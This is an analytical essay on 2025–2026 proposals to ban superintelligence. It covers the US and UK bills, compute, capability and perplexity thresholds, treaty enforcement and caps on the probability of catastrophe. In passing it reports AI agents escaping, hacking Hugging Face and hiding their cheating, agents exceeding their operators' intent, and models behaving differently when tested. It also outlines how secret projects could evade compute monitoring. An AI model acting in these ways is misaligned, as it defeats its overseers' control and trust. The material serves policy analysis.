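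Ball's complaint reflects a real problem, because scientists usually agree that a technology is safe only after people have used it for a long time. Airliners would meet both of the statement's conditions today, but only after decades of flights and crashes. A ban on development rules out that kind of experience, so the evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, which may not behave like stronger ones. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such conditions, and concluded that they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

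That goes too far, because nobody required those technologies to meet the conditions in advance. The ban's length depends on what "safely" means. Mowshowitz does not think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. On this view, the first condition resembles a limit on risk and the ban could end, though it probably could not if scientists demanded proof.

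Kokotajlo conceded that the statement was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". The blogger Scott Alexander argued that it did not need to be one, because a statement of values lets people see how many others share their view, and specific plans can follow. Two such plans followed within a year.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They were responding to the summer's incidents, including OpenAI's escaped agents. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The sponsors also argue that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had promised to stop if they could not keep their models safe,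 but had taken no "meaningful steps" to back up that promise. The sponsors give companies too little credit for the safeguards they added in 2025, but their criticism is fair about the promise to stop, which Anthropic had dropped.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the company would also have to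 submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The American bill's pause uses the same threshold as the EU's systemic-risk duties, but the bill would require a developer that crossed it to stop. Once the department opened, the rule would become a licensing system whose strictness would depend on what officials demanded.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also promise a "corporate death penalty," presumably forced dissolution. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone built. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building one.

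Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

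Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban. If Finke is right that the United States leads China by about seven months, Chinese developers who kept working could catch up during a longer pause, and setting up a federal department and writing its first rules could easily take more than seven months. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the risk that China would catch up.

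The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The day before the sponsors introduced it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Miotti's campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

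ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from before the bill's introduction, defines superintelligence in almost the same words as Sobel's version, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage national security by being able to neutralise, subvert or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't compare the system with human intelligence, so a brilliant scientific model without these abilities would be legal, while a much narrower system that could paralyse the police and the army through cyberattacks might not be.

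ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to work on developing superintelligence, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. The draft would also criminalize helping such work, and it treats two activities as help. One is making a system materially better at a "precursor skill", such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or designing weapons with little human direction. The other is automating AI research, if an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each important stage.

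The second of these would affect what leading companies do now. In late November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies "are now using AI to build their next models", with evidence that this speeds up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage. Under ControlAI's draft, a London laboratory could let AI agents run experiments as long as a person approved the plan at each stage, but its staff could face life in prison if they went ahead without that approval.

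A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with sales of £10 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million a day for a continuing offence. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its code and the hardware used to build it, except anything needed as evidence.

Under the draft, good intentions and compliance with a voluntary code are no defence to intentionally developing superintelligence. Other provisions do depend on risk. A person is reckless only if there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence and a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead. The home secretary would also have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, against improving the precursor skills, with a burden proportionate to the risk. ControlAI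 has therefore combined its ban with risk-based obligations, which makes sense because nobody can tell a developer exactly which training run will produce superintelligence.

The draft ban would also bind the Crown, so the army and the intelligence services would have to obey it, whereas the EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses. But the ban would cover only activities in the United Kingdom, so a company could avoid it by moving an entire project to Texas. This is one reason the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year.

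The government opposed the bill from the start. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were instead exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, including one at the government's own AI Security Institute.

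More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. Its second reading, when MPs debate a bill's main principles, was set for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time.

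MPs seem not to have debated Sobel's bill on that day. The Commons held a separate debate on AI on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the chamber's first on regulating advanced systems. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful models and for Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

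On 30 November, Burnham moved some way towards the campaigners by calling on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is close to the statement's demand that superintelligence be controllable, but it is not a ban. A company that believed it could control a superintelligence could accept the principle and keep building one.

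### How the definitions differ

| | Statement, October 2025 | Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | US bill, 23 September 2026 | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | All humans | "Human" performance | "Human" performance | No comparison |
| Level required | Significantly better | Equal or better | Better | Not applicable |
| Range of tasks | Essentially all | A broad range | Most | Not applicable |
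| Separate test of danger | None | Able to disempower humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Able to defeat state authorities and seriously damage national security |

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. The first version covered any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing chatbots arguably meet that description, since they translate, summarise, write code and answer exam questions at least as well as most people. According to Stan, the introduced version covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

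Even this is much wider than the statement's definition, mainly because "human" could mean an average adult or the world's best specialist. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 70 of 100 cognitive tasks and the best human on 20. It is a superintelligence if "human" in the law means the average adult, but far from one if it means the best human. To meet the statement's definition, it would have to beat everyone by a clear margin on nearly all 100 tasks.

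A court would probably prefer the narrower reading. The bill treats advanced AI and superintelligence as different things, and pausing advanced systems and later licensing them would make little sense if most were already illegal. Casar has also said the bill would not pause all AI. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the defendant, and they would look closely at a law that carries 20 years in prison. But a developer's lawyers would not want to rely on a future judgment, so the vague wording could deter work that the sponsors meant to allow.

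Another part of the bill may put existing models at greater risk. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because some models may already have these abilities. In 2025 OpenAI released an agent that it treated as able to help novices make biological or chemical threats. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. The department could respond to such evidence case by case if the precursors are only warning signs, but if they are grounds for a ban, the bill could outlaw several leading models without anyone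 having to decide whether they are superintelligent.

The bill's other definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like MIRI's similar definition, it has the drawback that nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. It raises no obvious problem for today's products.

### What happened to the lifting conditions

Neither text includes the statement's conditions for lifting a ban. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, and ControlAI's draft has no provision for ending its ban. Both are consistent with the statement, which sets conditions for ending a ban but doesn't require it to end once they are met. The drafters sided with signatories such as Moore and Fry over those, like Bengio, who hope to reach superintelligence safely. Their drafts are also closer to the outright "never" that Ball had preferred to a conditional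 ban.

A permanent statute is in some ways easier to end than the ban in the statement, because a later Congress or Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary vote, without any scientific consensus. It might do so if another country seemed about to build superintelligence first. Even a law that included the statement's two conditions could not guarantee that they would be met before repeal, since legislators cannot bind their successors. But including them would give a later legislature criteria for its decision and developers a reason to invest in safety research.

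In the American bill, only the pause has a condition for being lifted, and that condition is administrative. The department must be fully staffed and must have set clear rules. The bill doesn't require scientists to agree that the rules would work, or anyone to consult the public. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but this would prolong a pause that the same president presumably opposed. A government in a hurry could fill the posts quickly and issue clear but weak rules, which would end the pause even though nothing had become safer.

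### Model K

The statement would not stop the developer of Model K, because the model outperforms most experts in several fields but falls well short of significantly outperforming all humans at essentially everything. The developer could sell it and keep improving it until some later version had a real prospect of becoming superintelligent. The model's estimated 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe would make no difference, because the ban would apply based on how capable a system is, regardless of how much harm it might do.

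The American bill would affect Model K at once because the model's 3×10^25 operations are three times the threshold for advanced AI. If the company were still training it when the bill became law, training would have to stop until the new department was ready. The company would then need a charter, and the department would have to approve Model K before its release. If the rules required a risk estimate, officials would decide whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, and nothing reported about the bill would prevent them from accepting it.

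The company could use the pause to train a smaller model. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling about threefold a year, then after about a year a run just under 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as Model K. A long pause would therefore stop large training runs but not models this capable, unless Congress lowered the threshold.

Whether Model K could ever get a charter depends on how the bill defines "human" and "uplift". A model that outperforms most experts in several fields probably beats the average adult in many more, so if "human" means the average adult, Model K might count as a superintelligence. It would then be permanently illegal, and the department would supervise its destruction. If "human" means the best human, Model K would stay legal unless the bill also forbids models that help people design weapons. In the developer's own test,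 novices using Model K completed 35 percent of the steps in dangerous laboratory work. If novices without it completed 20 percent, a prosecutor could call the difference the "uplift" that the bill forbids, even if the company called it modest.

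## Can anyone tell when a line has been crossed?

Training compute is the easiest threshold to check, but it becomes a less reliable indicator of danger every year. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but their results are often too unclear to settle close cases. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a model outperforms "humans", and there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a ban that relied on the definition alone would probably take effect too late.

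### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, and an inspector can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the caps in MIRI's draft treaty both depend on this. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need only 10^24 in about 15 months.

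*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the rate ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Part of the spread comes from the choice of starting point, because if one company reached some level of ability inefficiently, the next company to reach it seems to have made a huge advance.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until Model K's abilities fit under MIRI's 10^24 cap |
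|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 37 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 23 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 10 months |

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too much. As companies spend more on training, models far from the frontier start to cross it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would have helped officials rely less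 on the threshold.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose, so a legislature that wanted both to place duties on the most advanced models and to ban a specific dangerous ability would need two thresholds. The EU's duties are meant for the most advanced models, so their threshold should rise as those models use more compute. A ban on any model that can help a novice make a pathogen targets a fixed ability, so its threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that ability.

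Raising the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP also carries the risk that the Commission would have to designate many of the world's most capable models one by one. This risk became clearer on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been much higher (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

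The disclosure is a bigger problem for American proposals, several of which already use 10^26 as a threshold. The federal testing in S. 2938 would have missed most of the year's Claude models. SB 53 is less affected, because one model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the law. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's biggest models may well have used more than 10^26, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models.

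### Computing that thresholds miss

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes how developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for solving problems), text written by other models, and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). Rules often don't count all of this compute.

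A distilled model's compute total can depend heavily on the counting method, even though the model's abilities stay the same. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and then uses 5×10^24 to teach a small model from its answers. The small model's total is half the EU's threshold if the regulator counts only its own training, but 10.5 times the threshold if the regulator adds the large model's training.

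Users add more computing after training. A "reasoning" model works through a problem before answering, and usually does better when given more time. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and China were relying on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. A threshold based on training compute does not count computing used later, even if a customer uses a thousand times the usual amount on one question.

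Barnett is less worried about this when a model is dangerous only if run on a great many chips. Running it would require a large cluster, where a treaty like MIRI's would already have inspectors. The EU and California have no inspectors watching chips, so they would have to detect such use some other way.

### What a capability test can prove

The usual test for biological weapons risk measures how much a model helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version in which novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference in success between the two groups is the model's contribution.

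The result is imprecise because people vary. Novices using Model K completed 35 percent of the steps on average. If there were 30 novices, and their scores typically differed from the average by about 20 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average would run from about 28 to 42 percent. The developer could not be sure that Model K was under its own limit of 40 percent, or that it was over its cautious competitor's limit of 30. With 200 novices, the interval would shrink to about 32 to 38 percent, which would be enough to place Model K between the two limits, but a company close to a launch may not want to spend the time and money on a trial of that size.

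The other main weakness of tests is that they tend to understate ability, and adding more novices would not fix this. Testers may not know the best way to prompt the model, or may leave out tools that a determined user would have. Anthropic found such mistakes in its own early tests. Someone may also discover a better technique a month after release, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A test can therefore be strong evidence that a model has an ability, but is much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

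Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that funds research on capability evaluations, judged that these tests were not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them. Barnett adds that researchers still have few detailed accounts of how a given ability would lead to catastrophe, which makes it hard to turn a test score into a level of risk. A regulator could know that novices scored 15 points higher and still have little idea how many more attacks to expect.

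General benchmarks are cheaper than trials with people, but they become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, a model can't get much above 93 percent without cheating, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 90 percent would have seemed demanding in 2020, but within a few years it would have been almost useless for identifying dangerous models.

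The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid this by combining many benchmarks into one score, which can keep rising after any one of them stops distinguishing between the best models. Its margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so that range covers about five months of progress. If a law had set its threshold at 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it.

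### OpenAI's alternative: how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. This measure would avoid one of the main problems with compute.

To find a model's perplexity, a tester gives it an unfamiliar passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. Suppose the probabilities for four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, the fourth root of that is about 0.35, and one divided by 0.35 gives a perplexity of about 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and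 lower values of either mean better predictions.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

A limit on loss is attractive because loss reflects better methods as well as more computing. A company that trains twice as efficiently as its rival can stay under a compute cap, but a loss limit would apply to both companies at the same loss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A developer can also track loss during training, so it could stop before the model is finished.

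Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measurements but objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. He uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to compare four OpenAI models, in figures that Faisal reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
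| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's published curve also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, before pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

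Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. In an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some real words zero probability, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

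His remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that does things its developers never intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A loss limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A strict cap on perplexity might therefore cut the pace to about 52 percent of what it would have been, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov treats halving as the most the cap could do, and doubts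 that the result would apply directly to the leading companies' models, because those companies would have strong reason to move their best people and most of their chips to kinds of training the cap didn't restrict.

People often complain that scores from different companies can't be compared. That is true at present, because each company uses its own test text and divides words into tokens differently. Ivanov's study suggests the scores could be made comparable. Ivanov corrected for the differences in tokens, tested every model on the same recent text, and got much the same answer whether the text was code or web pages. An auditor with access to the leading companies' models could presumably do the same.

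Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. The three additional measures are better targets than loss alone, but they are harder to measure, as Anthropic and METR found with AI's effect on the speed of AI research. Perplexity looks most useful as an addition to a compute threshold, because it would catch some efficient training runs that the threshold misses.

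### Superintelligence has no agreed test

Capability tests at least measure something definite, such as whether a novice can finish a laboratory protocol. Applying the definition in the October 2025 statement would require listing essentially all cognitive tasks, finding the best people in the world at each, and devising tests hard enough that a system could score well above them. If the best human scores 91 percent on an exam with a practical maximum of 93, no system can outperform that person by much.

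There is also no natural scale for marking where the line falls. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 does not really add the same amount of intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Loss has better-defined units but does not show what a model will be able to do. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on it.

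A ban that took effect only after proof of superintelligence would come too late, because developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it after training, when the violation has already happened. Ordering the company to destroy the model may not undo the violation. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The parameters of the best downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government.

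No one can be sure that a system is superintelligent until someone has built it, so no wording of a ban entirely removes the problem of telling when the line has been crossed. Lawmakers can ban something that comes earlier, as MIRI's proposal does with compute and the American and British bills do with precursor abilities, but such a ban may take effect too early and cover useful systems.

### When governments could lose the ability to enforce a limit

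A well-chosen line is useless if nobody can police it. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to use it. The paper assumes a treaty like MIRI's and examines what would make it unworkable.

| Change | Effect on a training cap | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to untracked owners | A secret project can collect enough for a large run | With difficulty |
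| More companies and countries learn to make advanced chips | Inspectors lose track of new chips | With difficulty |
| Someone learns to fool the monitoring equipment | Rivals stop trusting declared sites | Yes |
| Training works well across scattered sites | Many small, legal clusters can act as one large one | With difficulty |
| Algorithms keep getting more efficient | Dangerous models fit under the cap, then on unmonitored chips | Almost impossible |
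| Someone trains a dangerous model | A few chips can run it, and nobody can verify its deletion | Almost impossible |

The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in a few large data centres, but a cap can still fail if the remaining few percent are enough for one big training run. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave no sales records. Governments might also stockpile chips at military sites if they expected a treaty.

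Training across scattered computers is less advanced, but leading companies and small groups keep publishing better methods. In response, a treaty could limit the memory of unregistered clusters, reduce their permitted size, or have internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures would put more ordinary computer owners under surveillance.

More efficient algorithms are the hardest change to deal with, because nobody can take back an idea once it is published. If algorithms improved enough, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and controlling compute would no longer work. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

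The paper gives no dates. It argues that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many loose chips are too many, and before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do.

Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a hidden site with 1,000 chips. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of capacity would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, Kaplan's upper figure for most of the 2026 Claude models. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for two more years, the same chips could then train a model of the same ability in about 80 days. At threefold a year, it would take almost 11 months. The secret team would have to know the leading companies' methods, which are trade secrets, but some leak or are published.

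backslashN drew a similar conclusion from Kaplan's disclosure, calling it "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. Another commenter replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities turn out to need. If they first appear in models far larger than today's, inspectors have longer.

Barnett recommends acting early because the warning may come too late. The paper's measures are mostly modest. Governments would track existing chips and require new ones to report their location. They would also try to keep chip production concentrated, fund monitoring technology, make developers report abilities and accidents, and start talking to China. These are duties rather than bans, and most would be useful even to a government that never intended to stop anything. The most burdensome is probably discouraging sales of AI chips to small buyers in favour of renting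 them over the internet, since a university or start-up would then depend on a few large companies.

### Which lines suit a ban, and which suit a duty

A developer who could go to prison for breaking a ban needs to know in advance whether an act is illegal, and a rival government needs to check compliance without taking the developer's word. Only a limit on training compute comes close to meeting both needs, so it suits a ban on training better than any other line. It will cover some harmless models and, as methods improve, miss some dangerous ones. A ban that relied on it would also need limits on research and someone with the power to lower the compute limit quickly. A loss limit could support the compute limit once outside auditors had a common test.

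A compute threshold also works well for triggering a duty, because mistakes do less harm there than in a ban. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary testing. The larger danger is setting it too high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that the state did not consider the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Regulators need to hear about such events to learn where to set the other thresholds, and reporting them takes little effort.

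Capability tests suit duties and conditional bans on release, because they can come in time to keep a dangerous model from the public but too late to prevent its training. They are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A clear positive result is therefore good grounds for holding a model back, while a negative result should count for less, especially when it is close to the limit. Unclear results will be common, so the rule should specify who bears the burden of proof when they occur.

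The definition of superintelligence can describe what a ban is meant to prevent, and a court might use it against someone who openly set out to build such a system. But for everyday enforcement, the ban needs a compute or capability threshold well below superintelligence.

### Model K

Suppose Model K's developer spends another 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, and the model gains ten points on the ECI, as Claude Sonnet did across three versions. Its total compute rises from 3×10^25 to 3.1×10^25, so it crosses no new threshold in Europe or America. Its pretraining loss does not change, so a perplexity limit would not stop the extra training. MIRI's draft would forbid it because it is ten times the amount allowed for an existing model. The ban would apply whether the training improved the model's weapons advice or its tutoring.

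The developer would test the new version to find out which. If novices now completed 48 percent of the steps, testing 30 novices would be enough to show with reasonable confidence that Model K had passed the 40 percent limit. The company's framework would then require further safeguards before it released the new version, although a compute rule would treat the two versions almost identically.

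## Does any proposal limit the probability of catastrophe, and should it?

Compute, test scores and perplexity are substitutes for the chance that AI causes a disaster, which is what most people want to limit. A law could limit that chance directly, as American rules limit the risk from rocket launches, but no major AI law or developer framework appears to do so. Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the chance of human extinction to about 1 in 100 million a year. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would meet that limit, or even one a thousand times looser.

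### What the existing rules leave out

A cap on the probability of catastrophe must specify the harm, a time period and a maximum probability. Legislators and companies have often defined the harm, but have used words or other measures instead of a maximum probability.

| Rule or proposal | Harm it describes | How much risk it allows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No limit |
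| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No "unreasonable risk" |
| EU code of practice | Four compulsory risks, such as loss of control | Whatever the developer can justify, in words or numbers |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number; capability thresholds |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Human extinction | No number; a compute limit |
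| 2025 superintelligence statement | Loss of control, extinction and other harms | No number; scientists must agree it will be safe |

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that developers did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with risky applications only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they called a very vague threshold. They also noted that companies mostly asked whether a model could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. The leading companies' later frameworks still rely mainly on capability thresholds.

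### How a cap would work

Before capping the probability of catastrophe, a regulator has to decide which harms count. A 12-month period would suit companies' planning, but building a biological weapon with a model's help may take several years, so the period would end before the attack. The cap would probably have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their models worldwide. It would also have to specify how directly the model must cause the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting direct effects, so a terrorist's use of the model would count but the effects of job losses might not.

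For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, the proposals would usually count only the risk that AI adds. Measuring that added risk requires deciding whether the baseline includes rivals' models, a question that also arises under Anthropic's policy.

The limit also has to shrink as the regulator divides the risk into smaller parts. American launch rules once allowed 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. Likewise, if a country accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from all AI, and ten companies sell similar models, each company's share is about 1 in 100,000. If each company were allowed the full 1 in 10,000, the total could reach about 1 in 1,000.

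Most regulators copy their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, they range from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators instead tried to calculate a figure, using airline revenues to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. That method would work poorly for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model made it.

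Koessler and colleagues would use a cap mainly to set capability thresholds, and do not want it to decide cases by itself. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe without AI. If the cap allows AI to add a total of 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, AI can add 10 in a million to each group's chance. The capability threshold is then the level of help that would raise a group's chance from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. A developer can test how much its model helps, but only intelligence agencies are likely to know much about how many groups are trying.

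A company could also compare its risk estimate directly with the cap. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding the cap might require the company to run more tests, or to notify a regulator with the power to veto the release. They think risk thresholds should only "inform" such decisions until the estimates are more reliable. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the cap.

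### Russell's and Tegmark's figures

Russell told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Whitworth lists much higher estimates of the danger from AI executives, including 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 25 percent from Dario Amodei. Russell concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

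That multiple is correct if a 10 percent risk is spread over a century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the whole risk fell in a single year, it would be at least 10 million times Russell's limit. Whitworth reports the executives' figures without a time period, so they are hard to compare with any yearly cap.

Russell has given different answers. In testimony for the lawsuit between Musk and Sam Altman, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes, he put the acceptable risk of extinction closer to 1 in 100 million a year and compared it with the risk from asteroids. Two months later he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level was probably "zero". The difference would matter in a statute, because no amount of evidence can show that a risk is exactly zero.

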